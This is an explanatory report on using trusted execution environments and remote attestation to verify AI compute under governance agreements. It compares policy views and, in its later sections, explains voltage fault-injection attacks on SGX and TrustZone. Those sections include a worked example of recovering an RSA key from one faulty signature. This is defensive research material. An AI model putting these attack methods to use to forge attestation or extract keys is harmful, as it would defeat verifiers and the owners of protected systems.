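# Threat models for trusted execution hardware in AI compute verification

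## What trusted hardware proves and what a verifier of AI compute needs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed to stop the machine's operating system and administrator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Its main commercial use is in cloud computing, where customers run software on someone else's machine. Through a process called remote attestation, the hardware can also sign a statement of what it loaded, and a remote party can check the signature instead of relying on the machine owner's word.

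Several AI governance proposals would instead use such signed statements to check whether a company or state follows rules on the AI models it trains and runs. Regulators now rely mostly on what developers tell them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of confirming a reported compute figure. Rival states would have even less reason to trust each other's self-reported figures.

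*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, distinguishes the prover, who runs the chips and makes claims about them, from the verifier, who checks those claims. It focuses on large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. The verifier wants evidence it can believe, and the prover wants to supply it without handing over its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are among its most valuable secrets. In principle, a TEE serves both. Whether it does so in practice depends on the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, and TEE vendors designed theirs for the cloud.

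### From a running program to a signed report

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and change everything in memory. Whoever administers the server can therefore copy a customer's data or replace the customer's program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes this power away partly through access control, in which the processor refuses requests for protected memory that come from outside the TEE. Many designs also encrypt the protected memory with a key that no software on the host ever holds.

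Commercial TEEs differ in how much they protect. Intel SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single application. Intel TDX protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as a confidential virtual machine (CVM). AMD SEV-SNP does the same on AMD's server processors. Most AI computing runs on graphics processors (GPUs). One of these, NVIDIA's H100, has a confidential computing mode in which it exchanges encrypted data with a CVM on the host processor and supplies its own attestation.

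*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes AMD's design in detail from the hardware up. Each CVM has its own encryption key. Data is readable only inside the processor package, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts it on its way out to the memory chips. The cipher also uses the memory address, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. Writing the same data to the same address twice still produces the same ciphertext, which *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names as a major root cause of two physical attacks disclosed in 2025.

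Even if memory is encrypted, a hostile administrator could replace a page with an old copy or redirect the program to a different page. To prevent this, AMD's processor keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and the address that machine uses for it. A CVM that reads its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

A customer cannot see from outside whether a workload is running in a TEE. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by the head of an industry consortium, Bursell (2025) points out that if he asks an operator to run his workload in a TEE and the operator says it has, he can't rely on the answer, because he wanted a TEE precisely because he doesn't trust the operator. The evidence therefore has to come from the chip.

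The chip's evidence begins with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the hardware loaded into the TEE. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data; finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice.) On an AMD processor a small separate security processor builds the measurement page by page while it sets up the CVM:

d(i) = H( d(i−1), H(contents of page i), address, page type, permissions )

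Here H is the hash function SHA-384, d(i−1) is the running result, and the last value is the measurement. Each step includes the previous result, so changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses, changes the measurement. In a typical launch, the pages hold the virtual machine's firmware, the operating system's kernel and its start-up options, a small initial file system, and the processor's initial state. The measurement doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from disk or over the network, or anything that happens while it runs.

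A program inside the CVM can then request an attestation report, a block of about a kilobyte that contains the measurement, the firmware versions, an identifier of the chip, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes of the program's choosing. The security processor signs the report with the attestation key, a secret key that belongs to that chip. AMD derives the key from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture. Intel's method for TDX relies more on software. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an SGX enclave generates the attestation key, and a second Intel enclave checks the first and links the key to Intel's certificates.

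A verifier who receives the report has several things to check, and skipping any of them leaves a hole.

The certificate chain shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to check the vendor's list of revoked certificates and to keep their own copy of the root certificate, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one.

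The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, which the program puts into the report's 64 free bytes to show that the report is fresh. A report without the nonce may be an old one sent again. The same field can also hold a hash of the program's encryption key, which assures the verifier that its connection ends inside the TEE.

The firmware version matters because firmware is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. When a vendor fixes a flaw in the TCB, the verifier has to refuse reports from machines still on the old version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how, in earlier generations of AMD hardware, each chip signed all its reports with a single, unchanging key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and then forge reports for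 any version. AMD now derives a different attestation key for each version because of this weakness.

Finally, the verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects. To know that value, it must be able to rebuild the approved software byte for byte, which many software projects do not yet support. A match shows only which software started, so the report will be valid even if that software has a back door.

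### When the suspect owns the machine

Cloud customers fear the operator, but SEV-SNP's threat model still requires them to trust it in some respects. Asad and colleagues list what customers must trust: AMD's manufacturing, AMD's handling of its keys, the firmware, and the restraint of whoever physically hosts the hardware. The same company usually hosts the hardware and operates the hypervisor, so customers need not trust its software but must rely on it not to open the server and attach probes. This is defensible because a cloud provider has locked cages and a reputation to lose, and its realistic worry is a rogue employee.

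This defence does not hold in AI verification, where the prover owns the servers. The prover has root access (unlimited rights over the host software) and can keep a machine on a laboratory bench for as long as it likes. It also gains from a false report.

Verification also changes who may control the program inside the TEE. A cloud customer chooses that program and wants the protection to work. In verification, the prover may control both the program and the host, so the verifier has to worry about code that cooperates with the host. The measurement is then only as useful as the verifier's review of the code. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, draws a similar distinction between a user who sends trusted software to an untrusted machine and one who has to judge software that somebody else wrote.

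Remedies designed for the cloud do not always work for verifying AI compute. Sakurai's proposal against physical attacks is to have a reputable organisation certify which machines are in its guarded buildings, so that a verifier can reject a report from a machine in an attacker's hands. The proposal assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's own machines. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. But a verifier of AI compute has to treat the organisation itself as the possible attacker, and the certificate would confirm that the machine is in a building where the organisation can tamper with it.

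It helps to sort adversaries by what they can reach, because a given protection may hold at one level and fail at the next.

A privileged software adversary controls the machine's operating system, hypervisor and untrusted firmware but does not touch its hardware. TEEs are built to resist this attacker, which can read and write ordinary host memory, rearrange the tables that translate addresses, pause and resume a CVM at will and choose when interrupts arrive. On some processors it has also been able to change the supply voltage through an interface meant for tuning performance.

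An adversary with physical access can do all of that and also put devices between the processor and its memory, disturb the power supply from outside, or open the chip package. Vendors exclude these attacks from their threat models, and research on AI attestation has often done the same. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, excludes memory bus probes and the physical swapping of GPUs. These exclusions are reasonable for the paper's purposes, but they also apply to any verifier who adopts the scheme.

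The third level of adversary is the vendor, or a state that can compel or infiltrate the vendor. This adversary does not need to attack any machine. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify an attestation key can produce valid reports for any measurement without possessing the chip. The vendor or state could also build a flaw into the chip itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues took this as a reason to design a monitoring device in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides.

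Ansari also uses three tiers, but sorts adversaries by who they are: commercial, non-state or nation-state. These tiers do not match those in the other scheme. An ordinary company that owns its data centre is a commercial actor with full physical access, which puts it a level above the attacker TEE vendors had in mind.

### What the verifier wants to know

The prover makes its claims in a workload declaration, a statement of what ran on which chips, when, and with which model and data. The declaration usually identifies the model and data by their hashes, which commit the prover to particular content without revealing it. A verifier might want attestation to support three kinds of claim.

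Workload identity is the claim that, in a single event, a particular model run by particular code produced a given output from a given input. A training record is the claim that a model was produced from stated data and code, through stated steps and with a stated amount of computing. It covers many events across months and many chips. Chip usage is the claim that over some period a chip did a stated amount of work on stated workloads and nothing else significant, so the evidence must also cover the time between workloads.

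A prover's declarations can fail in three ways, and Gloria Z names a test for each. The declarations pass the accuracy test if what the prover declared really happened. They pass the test of adherence to the rule if what was declared was allowed. An honest declaration can fail this second test, as in Baker and colleagues' example of a developer who truthfully declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. The declarations pass the completeness test if they leave out no significant computation, whether on chips the verifier knows about or in a data centre it doesn't know exists.

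Accuracy is the easiest of these to check, because the verifier can sample the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, regardless of the log's length. But no amount of sampling from the log can find a workload that the prover never logged. Cankaya and colleagues draw their samples from hashes of all the traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary, so that the prover does not choose what is recorded.

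The prover and the verifier need different properties from a TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which hides the program and its data, from computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Customers buy TEEs for confidentiality, and the prover cares about it too. The verifier needs integrity first, because without it the verifier has no evidence that the prover's declaration is true, whereas a leak of secrets harms the prover but may leave the declaration true. Confidentiality also depends on integrity. As Gloria Z writes, "you can't have privacy without integrity", since an altered program could send the data elsewhere.

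Integrity also depends on secrecy, because the attestation key must stay secret. An attack that reads a TEE's memory without changing it may expose only a customer's prompts. But if it exposes the attestation key, the attacker can sign a report containing any measurement and pass the verifier's signature check, having run something else entirely, perhaps outside any TEE. This is a practical danger for SGX and TDX, which according to Sakurai hold the attestation key in main memory, where an attacker with physical access can extract it.

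In the cloud, revocation partly addresses key theft, because someone who notices the theft can tell the vendor, which then withdraws the certificate. But a prover that extracts the key from its own machine has no reason to tell anyone.

### A worked example: the declaration about model M

Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs whose owner declares that it runs only inference (the use of finished models) for a fixed set of models. One line of its log records that a certain server used model M on input X at a certain time and produced output Y, with hashes in place of all three. The prover supports the line with an attestation report. Nearly every step between the chip and the verifier requires trust.

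1. The server starts a CVM, and the processor measures the operating system and the program that will load and run the model. The verifier relies on the vendor's silicon and firmware to compute the hash correctly and to keep the host out afterwards.

2. The program loads M from disk. The launch measurement does not cover the weights, so the program must hash them itself. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments make this commitment today. The verifier relies on the program to hash everything that shapes the output, at the right moment. A careless scheme could let two quite different models share one hash, without anyone breaking the hash function.

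3. The CVM passes the heavy computation to a GPU, after checking the GPU's own attestation. A second chip, usually from a second vendor, joins the TCB.

4. The GPU returns Y, and the program writes the log entry. It hashes the entry together with the verifier's nonce, puts the result into the free field and requests a report. The measurement dates from the launch, so the verifier relies on nobody having subverted the running system since then.

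5. The chip signs the report. The verifier relies on the attestation key existing nowhere else, and in particular not in the hands of the prover, who has the chip.

6. The report crosses the prover's network. This step needs no trust as far as the content goes, because any alteration spoils the signature. The prover can withhold the report, but the verifier will notice that it is missing.

7. The verifier checks the chain, the nonce, the firmware version and the measurement. It relies on the vendor's certificate authority never having certified a false key, and on its own reviewers having understood the code behind the expected measurement.

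If all of this holds, the verifier has good evidence that the line in the log is accurate. Checking adherence requires a further comparison, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests matching the hash of the weights and inference code in use against the hash recorded when evaluators tested the model. It estimates that the technique is one to four years from being ready, and leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough or new ones are needed.

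Even genuine attestation reports do not show whether the owner is running other, unreported work. The host can start a second CVM beside the first, with another model and no logging, and neither CVM can detect the other. Gloria Z roughly estimates how much work could be hidden this way in the example data centre. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations per second and the owner diverts 1% of the total, the hidden work takes a little under four months to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

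## Three views on using trusted hardware for verification

People who work on AI verification disagree about how to respond to gaps like the hidden second CVM. Some would start with the confidential computing products that cloud companies already sell and fix the problems over time. Others think the designers of those products assumed too weak an attacker, and want new or hardened hardware. Still others would rely mainly on evidence gathered outside the chip, such as inspections and repeated calculations. Several authors hold more than one of these positions, and the disagreement is mostly about what a verifier should rely on first.

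### Political demand in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss AI risks with their rivals, but so far they mostly talk about warning each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and China planned to use talks in Shenzhen in November to work out how to alert each other to AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. They had discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September, but it was not yet operating. Days before the Shenzhen talks, the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, committing them to work together against theft and smuggling.

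None of the steps in VOA's account relies on hardware attestation. A warning system depends on each government choosing to report its own incidents, and a shared test method doesn't show which model the other side tested, so verification would make both more useful.

Export controls create a more immediate demand. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing the controls, because large-scale smuggling undermines them. A location claim is much simpler than a claim about a workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. To fake the chip's location, the owner would have to extract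 its signing key and use it elsewhere, so even this modest claim depends on keeping the key secret from whoever has the chip.

US rules now also depend on who uses a chip remotely. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, a rule effective from 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Attestation might help a data centre show that it stays below the limit, although the rule requires a licence rather than attestation.

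### Building on commercial confidential computing

Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 essay on TEEs during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it represents only the author's views. Gloria Z starts from the idea that physical limits are more reliable than promises. Ideally, a machine would be physically unable to do what an agreement forbids. A manufacturer could in theory build one model's weights into a chip's circuits so that the chip could run only that model, but developers release new models too often for the industry to accept this. The next best option is a chip on which nobody can run forbidden software undetected, and attestation comes closest to that.

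Attestation is also available now. Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent offer CVMs, and customers can move existing software into them without the rewriting that SGX used to require. Other hardware proposals would take years to reach data centres. Cryptography can already prove that a particular model produced an output without any trusted chip, but it slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

The essay's main argument is that AI is too valuable for governments to count on forcing companies to make their operations auditable, especially quickly, but that some companies are already building much of what an auditor needs because customers want privacy. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have published designs for AI services in which the company tries to prove that it cannot read its users' prompts. The user's app checks an attestation report before it sends anything,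 and the company has to publish source code or logs so that outsiders can judge what the report's measurement stands for.

An auditor would make nearly the same check as the app. A treaty body could therefore add requirements to a procedure that already runs every time a user connects, which is easier than persuading companies to install a compliance system that earns them nothing. Two of the remaining problems are that frontier models are too large for a single TEE and that outsiders must be able to review the software without learning trade secrets. Companies that sell private AI services have commercial reasons to solve both.

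Gloria Z also argues that preventing misuse does not require mass surveillance. The attested software could run a model only on prompts that have passed through a safety filter, and could record how much computing was used without recording what anyone wrote. It could send suspicious conversations to a second private system with its own attested rules. The auditor would check that this software is running without ever seeing the conversations. The auditor need not be a government, and could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI to spy on people.

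In the essay, Gloria Z expresses serious reservations and calls hardware auditability the biggest problem. Outsiders cannot see how a vendor designs and makes its chips, so attestation may only shift their trust from the operator to the vendor. Letting an auditor into the factory would shift it again, to the auditor. Gloria Z sorts the difficulties by what it would take to solve them. Software bugs and outdated firmware have known remedies. Open chip designs and software that anyone can rebuild exactly require money and willingness, and Gloria Z has become more hopeful about these since companies began to support projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for security chips. The problems of completeness and of vendors' power to create and certify keys have no settled solution.

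The commercial argument is weakest for the protections a treaty would need most. A company selling private AI has to reassure customers who worry about a dishonest operator, but, as the essay concedes, the company gains little from defending the machine against a state that owns it. Its customers also don't need proof that its other chips are idle. Market demand is therefore likely to produce better reports, public logs and reviewable software, but less likely to produce strong physical protection or a full account of what every chip did.

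### Hardware for a stronger adversary

O'Gara and colleagues wrote their paper after an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They note that engineers designed TEEs and similar components for "different threat models", in which the chip's user was not the suspected attacker. Once an agreement depends on a component, attackers also have more reason to break it, and a successful attack does more harm. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that current TEEs lack the physical security to protect against untrusted operators who face no inspections, and they ask researchers to test TEEs before anyone relies on them.

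It also questions whether a TEE is the right component for every task. A TEE can run any program, and it often shares resources such as memory caches with the rest of the processor, which attackers can exploit. Counting a chip's arithmetic operations might need only a secure meter and a small separate component that holds a key and signs the count. Engineers can examine a small component more thoroughly, and may even be able to prove mathematically that certain attacks on it are impossible. But a component with so little access may not collect enough information to identify the kind of work the chip is doing, and giving it more access also creates more opportunities for attack.

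The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the subject of a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that major states won't restrict their own AI development without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same. A neutral inspector could provide that assurance, but it is hard to think of one that every major power would let into its data centres. FlexHEG would replace the inspector with an open-source processor, sealed with the AI chip in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor would check the chip's work and reveal only agreed facts about it, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact figure.

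Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, identify two problems with running the checking software in a TEE. Such software would be relatively quick to deploy but "probably not secure against sophisticated actors" with unrestricted physical access. It can also support verification but can't enforce a rule, because the owner can still run other work outside the TEE.

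They still see uses for TEEs. Within one country, the limited security may be enough, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. Between countries, TEEs could serve while engineers develop something better, especially if seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies also help detect cheating. Work on the checking software would remain useful, since much of it could later run on dedicated hardware.

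The main weakness of this approach is how long it would take to deploy. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that flexHEG would probably have to be in large-scale use by 2027 to reach its full potential, because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using them for years. But they roughly estimated that a version built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer started work on it. They therefore also consider parts that could be added to existing machines. O'Gara and colleagues worry about the same delay, because manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips that lack any such mechanism.

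*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats flexHEG as still conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler measures in parallel. One is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to keep working. Another is the fixed set, which limits the group of chips that can exchange data at high speed.

One source of demand for flexHEG has since weakened. Petrie and colleagues expected companies' wish to protect their models from theft and US export controls to drive the technology's development. They pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required extensive security measures in certain foreign data centres that run controlled models. According to Holland & Knight, the US government had already said it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, along with its controls on model weights. Unless new export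 rules create demand, the case for purpose-built hardware now depends more on the customers whom Gloria Z also counts on.

Petrie and colleagues admit that even a finished device would have limits. It could not distinguish searching a program for security holes to repair them from searching for holes to exploit, because the computation is the same. It could govern only the most compute-intensive AI. If the main states trusted each other enough to accept less secure and less private methods, such as inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, they might not need flexHEG.

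### Evidence from outside the chip

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume that a well-resourced state may try to cheat, and that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet. They mainly argue that physical access can often replace those tools. To locate AI chips, for example, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras right away. Remote location reports signed by the chips would be less intrusive, but the chips' keys would first have to be much harder to extract.

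One proposal for checking that a data centre isn't carrying out a forbidden training run is to have it keep a register of what its chips have done. The verifier re-runs part of the declared work on equipment that both sides trust and compares the results. The data centre then has to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation. Power readings and limits on network traffic could supply further evidence. A stolen attestation key would be of little use against the re-running, because a false declaration would still produce a result that does not match.

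The price is political. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing equipment "a tall order", and they doubt that power readings alone could identify a workload if a state were trying to disguise it. Most of the methods they survey need years of research. They are not opposed to trusted hardware, either. They list flexHEG among the technologies whose development should start early, and suggest TEEs for tests in which one side wants to hide its model and the other wants to hide its questions. (Scher also advised Gloria Z on the essay, so these are hardly rival camps.)

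Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, include chip security features as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two more layers use devices attached from outside, one to copy network traffic and the other to measure physical signals such as power. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say the chip layer offers the closest view of what a chip is doing and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifier may not trust the supplier, and states might have to replace insecure chips. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

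External evidence is not automatically stronger. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the chip layer and the attached devices until research progresses substantially. The advantage of several layers comes from their independence. For example, if three layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all three 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if all three relied on the same signing key, someone who stole it might defeat them together, and the verifier would have much less protection than three independent layers provide.

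In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) also proposes layers, in his case for AI models that anyone can download: hardware (including TEEs and flexHEG), software, institutions and legal liability. Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, but Gomes gives his layers different jobs. Hardware can log a training run but can't hold anyone responsible for the harm that follows, while liability gives companies a reason to behave but does little to deter people with no commercial interests. If attestation failed, the other layers would not necessarily make up for it.

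### Outright rejection

Some readers who replied to Gloria Z's essay opposed using trusted hardware for verification at all. One had spent decades watching vendors use TEEs and related technology to enforce copying restrictions and protect their business models at users' expense, and thought nothing good could come of building on it. Another argued that privacy-preserving monitoring makes it easier for governments to introduce intrusive monitoring, and compared it with age checks that officials promote as harmless ways to protect children.

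These objections don't depend on whether TEEs are secure. If anything, the second becomes stronger as the hardware improves, because a government that wanted to monitor more could use the better hardware to do so. O'Gara and colleagues recall a precedent for such resistance, the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access people's voice messages. Concerns about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide adoption.

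The flexHEG reports offer a partial answer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules on a device could require the approval of several major states, and that a device which only verifies would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. The approval requirement would make it hard for one government to misuse the system for its own political ends, but it would protect citizens less if the governments agreed. The worry about expansion is plausible, since another reply to the essay proposed that every new advanced AI chip should run only software that an authority has approved, much as Apple controls which apps run on an iPhone.

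### Where the views combine and what divides them

In practice, the proposals overlap a good deal. Gloria Z would use power readings, network measurements and recomputation to look for unreported work. Petrie and colleagues imagine early systems that combine existing confidential computing with locks, seals and cameras, and later ones also supported by inspections and whistleblowers. All of these authors could support using TEEs in domestic regulation now while others develop stronger hardware and build up inspections.

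The three views would differ on how much weight to give a signed report from a chip held by a rival state if that report were the only evidence for an important claim. The appropriate weight depends on several questions.

1. Can host software make a protected processor compute wrongly? Commercial TEEs could survive such flaws if vendors fix them quickly and verifiers refuse reports from machines without the fix.

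2. Can host software forge the attestation report? Forged reports would damage the commercial approach far more than leaks of data would.

3. Does physical possession of the machine defeat it? The case for purpose-built hardware rests largely on the answer. Cheap physical attacks would confine commercial TEEs to places where the owner cannot freely open the servers.

4. Does the protection extend to AI accelerators and clusters? Protecting only the host processor would leave out the chips that do most of the work.

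5. Can attestation establish which workload ran? The commercial approach assumes that it can, provided that reviewers understand the attested software.

6. Can attestation vouch for the record of a training run? A record that covers months of work on thousands of chips has many more places for a false entry, and recomputation may be a better way to find one.

7. Can attestation account for everything a chip did? If not, a verifier will need outside measurements however secure the TEE is.

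8. Who holds the keys, and how much tampering must be prevented? Rival states may never accept a vendor based in one of them as the final authority. They might accept less physical protection, however, if it is enough to discover tampering afterwards.

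## Can host software make a protected processor compute wrongly?

A TEE keeps the machine's administrator out of protected memory, but the administrator still controls much of the surrounding hardware, which on some processors has included the supply voltage. From 2017 onwards, researchers used this control to make protected programs miscalculate, then used the errors to steal keys and cause wrong decisions. The attacks required no physical access, so a privileged software adversary could carry them out.

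### Why low voltage causes errors

A processor works in time with a clock. At each tick, small storage cells called flip-flops take in the values at their inputs and pass them on to the logic circuits that follow. The signals then have until the next tick to travel through the logic to the next row of flip-flops. They also have to arrive slightly early, because a flip-flop needs its input to hold steady for a short "setup time" before the tick. The circuit gives the right answer only if

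clock period ≥ propagation delay + setup time

where the propagation delay is the time that signals need on the slowest path.

Suppose a processor runs at 2 GHz, with a tick every 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the slowest path takes 430 picoseconds and the setup time is 40, the total is 470, which leaves 30 to spare. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If a drop in voltage slows the path by 10%, the signals need 473 picoseconds and the total rises to 513. The tick now comes too soon, and the flip-flop keeps an old value, perhaps a 0 where there should be a 1. The processor may continue with the wrong bit without detecting the error. Raising the clock frequency has the same effect, because it shortens the clock period.

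Manufacturers let software adjust a chip's voltage and frequency to save energy. The power a chip uses in switching is proportional to the frequency and to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 10% saves 19% of that power (1 − 0.9²). The same controls usually apply to a whole core, whether it is running ordinary software or a protected program.

Memory encryption does not prevent these errors. SGX also attaches a code to the encrypted data that reveals tampering. This is enough to stop Rowhammer, an older technique in which a program accesses memory in patterns that flip bits in neighbouring cells. When the processor reads the altered data back, the check fails and the machine halts. A voltage fault corrupts the result inside the processor, before it reaches the encryption engine, which then encrypts and authenticates the wrong result as it would the right one.

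### Attacks on phones and on Intel's enclaves

In *CLKscrew*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) were the first to use a processor's energy management to attack a TEE. They attacked the Nexus 6, a phone with ARM TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal mode and a trusted one. They assumed an attacker who controlled the phone's operating system. The hardware let such an attacker set combinations of voltage and frequency far outside the manufacturer's recommended range. Each core also had its own clock, so the attacking program could speed up the victim's core while running safely on another.

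Their first attack recovered a secret key for AES, a standard cipher. If an error changes a single byte at the right point during encryption, comparing the wrong output with the correct one cuts the number of possible keys from 2^128 to about 4,000. The researchers needed 20 attempts on average to produce such an error, then 12 minutes of calculation to list the candidate keys. They had no access to a real AES program inside TrustZone, so they wrote a textbook version and installed it themselves. The experiment shows that the isolation can fail, but not how a commercial program with its own safeguards would have done.

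The second attack targeted the phone's real firmware. The phone accepts new code into TrustZone only if the code has a valid RSA signature. RSA relies on a public number N that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can forge signatures, but nobody knows a practical way to find them when N is large enough. Tang and colleagues corrupted the phone's copy of N while the phone was checking a signature. They picked a corrupted value that was easy to factor, worked out the matching secret key, and signed their own code with it. The phone then accepted the code.

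The attacker had to disturb a step that took about 65,000 clock cycles out of more than a billion. About one attempt in 65 produced the intended fault, but the attacker could keep trying.

In 2019, three groups of researchers overcame the obstacles that had made Intel's processors look like harder targets. In the chips that researchers tested, all the cores shared one voltage supply, so an attacker who lowered the voltage also put the attacking program at risk. Intel's processors also detect and correct some hardware errors, and Intel had not documented the interface that let software change the voltage.

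In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used voltage requests from host software to make all nine Intel Core chips they tested miscalculate. The chips had SGX and covered six models. An older Xeon server processor without SGX did not respond to the requests. The researchers assumed root access to the host, as Intel's own threat model for SGX does. They attacked test enclaves that used Intel's cryptographic code, recovering a full 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty result and an AES key in a couple of minutes.

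They then showed that the danger extends beyond cryptography. Programs often multiply two numbers to work out where an item is stored in memory, and multiplication was one of the easier operations to disturb. In one test, an enclave kept a list of the software authors it approved. A faulty multiplication made the enclave read from the attacker's unprotected memory instead, where it found a false entry and approved the attacker. This almost always worked within 100 tries, even though the enclave's code had no bug. But the researchers had to give the list about 530,000 entries, because multiplying small numbers rarely produced an error before the machine crashed.

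*V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) focused on changing an enclave's behaviour and tested three Intel Core processors. A demonstration enclave program compared a calculated value with the correct one, so only a hardware error could make it take the branch for a mismatch. On three of the four cores of one chip, the attack made the program take that branch in 96% to 99% of runs under the best conditions.

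The researchers also attacked Intel's version of OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, while it calculated an HMAC. An HMAC is a keyed checksum that reveals changes to a message. On one core of another chip, about 96% of the calculations on short messages came out wrong, but a different core of that chip gave no errors in the same test. A wrong checksum will usually make a program reject a valid message, which helps an attacker less than making the program take a wrong branch.

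The third group, Pengfei Qiu and colleagues, published VoltJockey in two papers, one on TrustZone and one on SGX. According to Kenjar and colleagues, the TrustZone paper independently reproduced CLKscrew's findings on the same model of phone.

### How one wrong signature gives away a key

A random error can reveal an RSA secret key because of a common shortcut in signing. To sign a message, a program raises it to a secret power and takes the remainder after division by N. Many programs do this separately for each of N's two prime factors and then combine the results, which is about four times faster.

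A small example uses N = 55 = 5 × 11, the public exponent e = 3 and the message 2. The half of the calculation for the prime 5 gives 3, and the half for 11 gives 7. The signature is 18, the only number below 55 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11. Anyone can check it with the public numbers by dividing 18³, or 5,832, by 55 and confirming that the remainder is the message, 2.

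Now suppose that a voltage fault spoils the second half, so that it gives 8 instead of 7. The program combines 3 and 8 and outputs the signature 8. The attacker subtracts the message from the cube of this signature:

8³ − 2 = 510

510 is still a multiple of 5 because the first half was correct, but it is not a multiple of 11 because the second half was wrong. The greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is therefore 5, one of the secret primes, and dividing 55 by 5 gives the other.

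Computers can find greatest common divisors quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, like those used in RSA. The attacker needs only the message and one signature with an error in one half. The attack fails if both halves are wrong, and Murdock and colleagues think this is why their first faulty results were useless.

The researchers also caused errors in elliptic-curve signatures, which rest on different mathematics, but left it to others to find out whether those errors could expose a key.

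### Intel's fix and a route around it

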